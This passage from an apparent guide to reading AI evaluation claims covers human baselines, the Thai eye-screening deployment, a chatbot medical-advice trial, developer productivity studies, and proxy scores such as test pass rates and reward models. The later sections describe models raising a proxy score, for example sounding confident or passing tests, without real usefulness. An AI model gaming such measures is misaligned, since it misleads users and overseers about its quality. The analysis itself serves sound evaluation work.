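The verdict also depends on which professional supplies the human translation. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) ordered a second translation from another company. Raters preferred this second translation to the machine's for fluency, but not significantly for accuracy, apparently because heavy editing had removed some of its content. In a sample of 150 sentences, a bilingual reader found at least one error in 118 of the machine's translations, close to the 103 in the second professional translation but clearly more than the 81 in the first.

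### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. The score, 297, was high enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. The percentile is disputed because it depends on which test-takers GPT-4 is compared with.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the percentile to figures from the February exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than test-takers in general. Tech Brew (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored at about the 69th percentile against a recent July group. The abstract quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024) estimates that GPT-4 scored at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays against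 first-time test-takers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* notes that the original researchers reject the lower ranking.

According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a legal education course that the fairest comparison is with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with lawyers. Comparing GPT-4 only with those who passed must lower its percentile further, because that removes the weakest scorers. GPT-4's answers are the same in all these comparisons, so a percentile means little unless the reader knows who is in the comparison group.

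### Comparisons with paid professionals

Newer comparisons avoid many of these weaknesses. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to create tasks based on their own work. A typical task might require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. The 220 tasks in the main comparison took the professionals nearly seven hours each on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabeled human and model versions, spending over an hour on each comparison.

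In the original GDPval study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In later results, the top model won or tied about 74%. Parity on this measure is somewhat above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. If a share t of comparisons are ties, two equally good sides each win or tie (1 + t)/2 of the time, which is 55% when a tenth are ties. The later figure is therefore above parity unless almost half of the comparisons were ties.

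GDPval still leaves some doubts. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they may have recognized a model's work by its style (Grok sometimes referred to itself by name). A win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a catastrophic one. When graders reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 29% of it unfit for use, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic. The models also received complete instructions, which real clients rarely give, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length.

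Comparing models with an employer's own standard can give a different result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. But OpenAI promises "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both claims could be true, since an employer may ask for more than its industry's usual standard, or for different work.

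### Questions to ask of any comparison

The table puts the same five questions to three of these comparisons.

| Question | SQuAD | Microsoft's translation test | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the task? | Crowd workers | Translators from a commercial supplier | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average |
| What pay, time and instructions did they have? | $9 an hour, 24 seconds a question, shortest phrase | Translate from scratch, without online tools | Good pay, by OpenAI's account, and nearly seven hours a task |
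| How many answers make up the human score? | One of at least three per question | One translation per sentence | One piece of work per task |
| Who judged, and from what? | A program that matched words | Bilingual crowd workers, from single sentences | Professionals in the same field, from the complete work |
| What counts as matching humans? | An equal or higher average | No significant difference | Winning or tying about half the time |

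Readers often can't answer such questions, because developers don't publish the details. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that process images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time the people had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, draws on work by Wei and colleagues (2025) on the design of human comparisons. It says a rigorous comparison is necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a claim about a model's abilities.

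### Experts and the usual means

Some results need no human baseline. If an AI system writes a proof and a computer verifies every step, the proof is correct whether or not a person could have found it. People only have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

A professional deciding whether to use a model should compare working with it to working alone. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this for GPT-5, which produced its work about 90 times faster than the professionals and was judged better than theirs 39.0% of the time. If a professional tries the model once, spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and does the whole task alone whenever the model's version is not better, the average time is about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. Working without the model takes 404 minutes, so using it makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. This calculation is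 somewhat pessimistic, because a professional could often repair the model's version instead of starting again.

People often have no expert to turn to. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* raises the hope that such technology will help people who could not afford a lawyer. For them, it hardly matters whether GPT-4 is at the 90th percentile of test-takers or the 62nd, as long as its advice is better than what they would find by searching the web. Similarly, a translation from Chinese that professionals consider inferior can be very useful to somebody who can't read the original.

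People differ in how they would get advice without a chatbot, so the same chatbot can help one group and harm another. Suppose professionals give the right advice 90% of the time, and people who manage by themselves get it right 50% of the time. If a share q of a group would have consulted a professional, the group's average accuracy without the chatbot is 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 + 0.4q. If everyone instead relies on a chatbot that is right 70% of the time in actual use, average accuracy improves only if q is below one half. The chatbot would therefore help where few people can see a professional, but do harm where most people would have seen one.

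A model that beats experts on a benchmark may also fail to help. The text-only model that outscored radiologists could not look at an X-ray. Even when a model's skill is real, doctors tested on written cases lose one of their main advantages, the ability to examine patients and ask about facts the patients left out. A model that outscores doctors could still give worse advice than they would in a consultation.

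## Checking how people will use the output

A system can beat a fair human baseline and still not help anyone, because people have to give it inputs, interpret its outputs and act on them. The eye-screening system that Google tested in Thailand is one of the best-documented early examples of a system that did not fit its users' workflow.

### Accurate photographs and awkward clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that results could take up to ten weeks, while Google's system could in principle give one in under ten minutes.

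The system had done well in a demanding test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports its results on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme. It caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's usual graders caught 74%. It correctly cleared 96% of the other cases, compared with 98% for the graders. These figures are probably too high for both, because specialists mostly rechecked photographs on which the system and the grader disagreed. After a correction for this, the system caught 86% of the cases that needed referral and the graders 61%, so its lead hardly changed.

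*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) then studied how nurses used the system in 11 clinics, through eight months of watching eye screenings and interviewing the nurses. Google had designed the system to reject any photograph below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that the rejection rate ranged from 8% to 39%.

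Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they thought the eye was healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload each photograph, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in two hours.

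A rough calculation shows how much the rejections could matter. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 need a specialist, and the system catches 97% of those and clears 96% of the rest. If every photograph is usable, it refers 97 patients correctly and 36 unnecessarily. Now suppose it rejects the photographs of 200 patients, at the same rate for those who need a specialist and those who don't, and all 200 have to travel to one. It correctly refers 78 of the 80 remaining patients who need a specialist and wrongly refers 29 of the 720 who don't. The clinic now sends 307 people to a specialist instead of 133, and only about 32% of them need to go, down from 73%, even though the system is as accurate as before on the photographs it accepts.

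The 2019 test could not show this because Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs, about 15%, that the system, the grader or both had marked as unusable. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the system's performance. Leaving out such photographs is sensible when measuring how well a system grades, but a clinic still has to decide what to do with the patients whose photographs it can't use. A test on stored photographs also involves no queues or slow uploads.

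Accepting more photographs would not have been an easy solution. In a sample of photographs that the system and the usual grader disagreed about accepting as usable, specialists sided with the system about 71% of the time. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team began having eye specialists review the unusable photographs alongside the patients' records, instead of automatically sending those patients to an ophthalmologist. The new referral rule avoided some unnecessary trips without changing the model.

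The system's accuracy stayed high in the clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine sites. For disease that threatened a patient's sight, the system was 94.7% accurate, and the retinal specialists who checked the same photographs were 93.5% accurate. Yet 31.5% of patients were referred, for reasons that included unusable photographs and poor eyesight as well as disease. An evaluation that looked only for a fall in accuracy would have found no transfer failure.

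The system also had benefits. Nurses could refer a patient with a positive result immediately, and Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own. Some nurses had also hoped to use the results to support their own readings because, as one told Beede and colleagues, the doctors "don’t believe us". It is less clear whether patients' health improved. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call advantages such as better attendance at follow-up appointments "implied but unproven", and point out that an accurate referral does little good if no specialist is available.

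### A trial with members of the public

A chatbot needs a user who can describe the problem and recognise the useful part of the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether people can do this. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used their usual means, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service.

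Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and history, so participants had to work out what mattered. They chose one of five actions, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors had independently listed the relevant conditions, and a participant got credit for naming any one of these conditions. Each group gave 600 responses.

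The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which makes it possible to see where the right answer was lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation with the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
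| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. One reason is that users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One user with the gallstones scenario, for example, never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

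In the most striking example, two people worked from the scenario of a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues fairly present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. This is another case of the preformulation gap, since both people had that deciding fact in their written scenario.

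The larger loss came after the model had given a relevant answer. Even if every correct final answer came from the conversation, only about half of the users who were shown a relevant condition went on to name one (34.5 / 69 = 0.5). The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct. So users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

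The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used a model. If 34.5% of the model users had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.345 / 0.655, or 0.53. The control group's odds would then have been 0.93, a success rate of about 48%. The control group's true rate is probably a little lower, since 34.5% is the upper limit for the model users. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that needed ruling out.

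The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action. About 43% of all responses were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Choosing the right action matters more than naming the condition, because someone who goes to hospital in time can leave the diagnosis to the staff. Alone, the models chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases, which a reader would not have guessed from their 94.9% on naming conditions. Even users who followed the models' advice perfectly would therefore often have gone wrong.

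### Why exams and simulated users did not predict it

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. Across the scenarios, exam scores and users' results were largely unrelated.

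Noise may partly explain why that relationship is weak. There were only six MedQA questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, so one lucky answer could move a score by 10 points or more. The comparison also tests whether users do best on the topics where their model does best, while someone choosing between models wants to know which model's users will do best overall. There were only three models to compare in that way, and their order changed at each stage. Command R+ did worst alone and was best at bringing up a relevant condition in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The differences were small enough that this could be chance, but the results don't support the idea that the model that does best alone is the best one for users.

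The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use plain language and no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right action 57.3% of the time. Their choices were also too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's success. The experiments that split benchmark tasks over several messages also relied on simulated users, so they may have missed losses that occur when real people read the answers.

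User satisfaction would have been misleading too. People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to family and friends for medical purposes.

### Whether the result still holds

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are old. An OpenAI spokesperson said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that the company had phased out its model used in the trial and that its current models were significantly better at answering health questions. That is very likely true, but the models could already identify most of the conditions in 2024. Users would benefit more from a model that asked for missing facts and made its main recommendation hard to overlook. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for health advice to patients, suggests that the best reply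 to a vague complaint may be a few questions and a brief safety warning. A long answer that mixes home remedies, emergency signs and follow-up questions leaves the patient to decide which part applies.

No comparable trial with models released in 2026 seems to have appeared yet. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) help explain why in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They examined 11,628 publications on language models in medicine from January 2023 to June 2026 and found only 84 randomised trials. Among the trials that named a model, the median trial tested one released 21 months earlier, and 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating.

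Trials are slow, but that may not be the main reason they test old models. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked only at studies of model families still in development, the models in trials were no older than those in other studies. Only 22 such trials were included, so this is suggestive at best. If the finding holds, researchers could get much more current evidence by choosing newer models when they register a trial.

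The other open question is how people behave when they are really ill. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford University, told The Star that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. Real patients could do better because they can say exactly where it hurts and answer unexpected questions, or worse because they may be frightened, in pain or unaware of which facts matter. Studies of real use seldom follow people far enough to settle this. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* collected 116,890 sessions on a public symptom checker in 2025, but it recorded what users said they would do next, not what they did. A 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found the same limitation in experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice.

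### Programmers with and without AI

Programming is a useful contrast because the users are experts and can usually check whether an answer works. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two experiments with experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools, then compared how long the two sets of tasks took.

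| Experiment | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 developers from the first experiment | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

In the first experiment, AI tools slowed the developers down. Programming benchmarks had done little to predict this, because a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified counts how many bugs a model can fix, while a developer also has to describe the bug, wait for the fix and decide whether to trust it. The later results look better but are still compatible with no effect, because both intervals include zero.

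METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

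A few missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment will show no saving.

Among the tasks that remained, some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the average time without AI would be too low. Timing was also difficult because a developer might start an AI agent on one task and work on something else while it ran. Some developers said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, which a comparison of hours doesn't capture.

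Not all of this means the true benefit is larger. If a developer would never have spent 20 hours on a task without AI, doing it in 2 hours with AI hasn't saved 18. The developer has gained a piece of work that was worth at least 2 hours of effort and perhaps not much more. Mainly because of what developers said, METR believes AI was speeding them up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. The developers' own estimates can't show this either, because METR's earlier study found such estimates to be quite unreliable. Both experiments also predate the models of late 2026.

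### What changes when people use a model directly

The Thai nurses had very little room to adapt because the system's place in the clinic was fixed. Until the researchers changed the rule, a nurse had to refer any patient whose photograph the system rejected, even if the nurse could see that the eye was healthy. A member of the public using a chatbot can choose what to ask, rephrase the question, check the answer elsewhere or call a doctor instead. The developers in METR's study even shifted their work towards tasks that suited the tools. The earlier failures may therefore make language models look less useful than they are, at least once people have learned where a model helps.

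The participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues had some of the same freedom, but it didn't help them much. They could send as many messages as they liked. One rescued a conversation after Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, but most participants ended without naming a relevant condition. However, they couldn't choose the task, as real users can, and they had only two scenarios in which to learn.

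Feedback is probably an important part of the difference. A developer can run a program and often see within minutes that it fails. Somebody who follows bad advice about a headache may find out days later or never, and until then may have only the tone of the answer to judge it by. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". If feedback matters in this way, people should get better at using chatbots for tasks such as spreadsheet formulas, where mistakes show up quickly, and improve much less at using them for symptoms or legal deadlines. Neither study tested this directly.

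Such mistakes are more serious when no professional checks the output. In the 2022 Thai study, a retinal specialist checked every photograph as a safety measure. A 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. They make up about 13% of all adults, and nobody is checking the chatbot's answer when they make that decision. If it wrongly reassures them, as critics say ChatGPT Health did in some emergencies, they may never see a provider who would have caught the mistake.

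Giving the output to a professional doesn't guarantee that it will be used well either. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. Hospital staff can also come to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms, as with some sepsis alerts.

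Some of the misfit may be easy to reduce. In the small experiment by Hua and colleagues, none of the 12 conversations without special instructions included a summary that the patient could read out to a clinician, but 10 of the 12 with a short instruction did. Such a summary could help patients who go on to see a doctor.

To check for workflow misfit, a reader can follow the output from the person's problem to the person's action and ask how many people drop out at each step. The largest loss came before the eye-screening system had graded anything, and in the trial with the public by Bean and colleagues, it came after the model had given a relevant answer. A developer's claim that a model helps users should therefore rest on a test that randomly assigns ordinary people to solve a problem either with the model or by their usual means. Participants in the Bean trial received £2.25 each, about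 £2,900 in total. Even with doctors and staff to pay as well, cost is a poor reason for a large company to skip such a test.

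## Checking what the score and the training reward

A randomised trial measures the outcome that matters, but developers can't run one after every change to a model. For everyday training and testing, they rely on something a computer can count quickly, such as how many programs pass their tests or how many users press the thumbs-up button. Any such count is a proxy objective. A system can raise the count without improving the outcome, and a benchmark that uses the same count can't reveal this.

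### How a proxy separates from the goal

Suppose an answer's score S is the sum of its real usefulness G and something else that the scorer responds to, E, such as a confident tone:

S = G + E

Suppose also that G and E are independent and that each follows a bell curve centred on zero, with variances V(G) and V(E). Among answers with the score S, the average usefulness is then

average G = S × V(G) / (V(G) + V(E))

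If usefulness and tone vary equally, an answer's usefulness is on average half its score. Answers that score 2 have an average usefulness of 1, and those that score 6 average 3. A developer who selects harder on the score still gets more useful answers on average, but the gap between score and usefulness also grows, in this case from 1 point to 3.

Training can do more damage than selection because it changes the answers as well as choosing among them. If a confident tone is easier to learn than accuracy, training will mostly make the answers sound more confident, and may even make them less useful. E may also be consistently lower for one group of people than for another. The score can then be accurate by its own standard and still be unfair to that group.

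### Health costs in place of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people a year. This one used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

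The program predicted costs well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Cost reflects access to care as well as need, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

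To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity, but a better program would not necessarily achieve it. The researchers also trained three new programs on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted, and the highest Black share any of them produced was 26.7%.

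| What the new program predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Someone comparing these programs on costs alone would have preferred the first, and could not have told from the gap of about 4 points that the last one selected nearly twice the share of Black patients. Doctors did little to correct the original program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

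The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and the training method the same. At equal scores, Black patients in the manufacturer's data had 48,772 more active illnesses than White patients under the old target and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%. The new target is still a proxy, because the sickest patients are not always the ones extra care would help most.

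### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that warned hospital staff when patients were at risk. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic reported that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, and the model caught 843 of them (33%) and missed 1,709. It raised alerts on 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Sepsis also occurred in 5.4% of the 31,484 stays without an alert. An alert therefore indicated a higher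 risk of sepsis, but the absence of one did not rule it out.

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a fair objection to the 12% and the 33%, since a different alert threshold would have changed both, but the threshold doesn't affect the AUC.

The labels are harder to judge. The model had learned from billing codes, the diagnoses that hospitals list when they ask for payment, while the Michigan researchers looked for signs of infection and failing organs in clinical records. A model that learned one definition tends to look worse under another, even if it still does its original task equally well, so the change of definition may explain some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. This explanation doesn't help the hospital much, because staff need to know who is becoming ill, and billing codes don't show the cases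 that everybody missed or when sepsis began.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) names the labels as one possible reason for the poor results. Another is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model's score could rise because of the doctor's suspicion, and the resulting alert would tell the doctor nothing new. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this mattered. When it counted only scores from before clinicians began to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Relying on the doctor's suspicion is a kind of shortcut, and the choice of target made it useful, because a patient whom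 doctors treat for sepsis is also likely to get a sepsis code.

Results at other hospitals varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so the model did about as well as Epic had reported in at least one of them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version was trained on each hospital's own data to predict sepsis under a clinical definition. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's new figures of 0.83 to 0.86, while the first had 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians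 showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The better target probably explains part of the improvement, but Epic changed the type of model and added local training at the same time, so nobody can say how much.

Even with a good AUC, the score gave staff many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of visits with an alert involved sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could have missed many more cases or raised many more false alarms. The share of correct alerts also depends on how they are counted. At Michigan, sepsis developed in 13% of visits with an alert, but only 2% of individual scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours.

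The clinical definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would not count as a missed case. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Code that passes its tests

For language models, the closest parallel to the billing code is the automated software test, which can be as misleading because it checks only what its author thought of. METR, whose trials measured how AI tools affect developers' speed, published a review of this problem in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, were recruited from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between 2024 and 2025, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

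Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that 34% approval would count as 50%. The adjusted approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

Those two gaps imply that nearly 60% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% satisfied a maintainer, or a third after the adjustment. The adjustment is rough because the human approval rate is based on 47 changes and has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer would be about 20 points if the human approval rate were 61%, and about 27 if it were 75%, so the main finding holds in both cases.

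Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the fault, or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The second kind of flaw may not matter to someone who needs a script once, but it will matter to a company that has to maintain the code for years. The flaws also differed between models with similar scores. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet METR found that the quality of GPT-5's code was substantially lower than that of the Claude models.

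METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. All five models are also well behind those of late 2026. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference mostly disappeared when it compared only the best model of each period.

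Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, partly because of contamination, and then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

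The audit describes faults that can raise or lower scores. As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests require details that are missing from the instructions, so correct work fails. Some instructions omit a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

The faults can't all have lowered scores. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers thought that overly lenient tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault should have made them harder or impossible. (With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it passed at least 26.) The model may have guessed the hidden requirements or learned them from the public code, or some faults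 may have been less serious than the reviewers thought. In any case, a reader can't correct the score by adding or subtracting 30%.

A sample of judged work allows a better correction. If a model passes a share p of the tests, and people would accept a share a of the passing work and a share b of the failing work, then

share of work people would accept = p × a + (1 − p) × b

With p = 0.80, a = 0.60 and b = 0.10, the result is 0.48 + 0.02, or 50%. A company could estimate a and b by asking its engineers to judge 50 passing and 50 failing attempts. The estimates would be accurate only to within about 7 points, but they would be much more informative than the pass rate alone. The engineers should judge each model separately, since two models with the same p can differ in a.

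Few benchmark makers publish anything of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and that figure includes papers that merely suggested their design captured what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

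A borrowed test can mislead, and the review gives the AIME as an example. This mathematics competition does not allow calculators, so its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score may therefore be a poor predictor of how it does on problems with awkward numbers. When two of the experts read the same paper, their judgements were only moderately consistent, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

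### Training on approval

Scoring rules affect what a reader believes about a model, but training rules change the model itself. One common method starts by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a number r that predicts these choices. In the usual version,

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

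The language model then learns to produce answers with a high r, subject to a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best it can do is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

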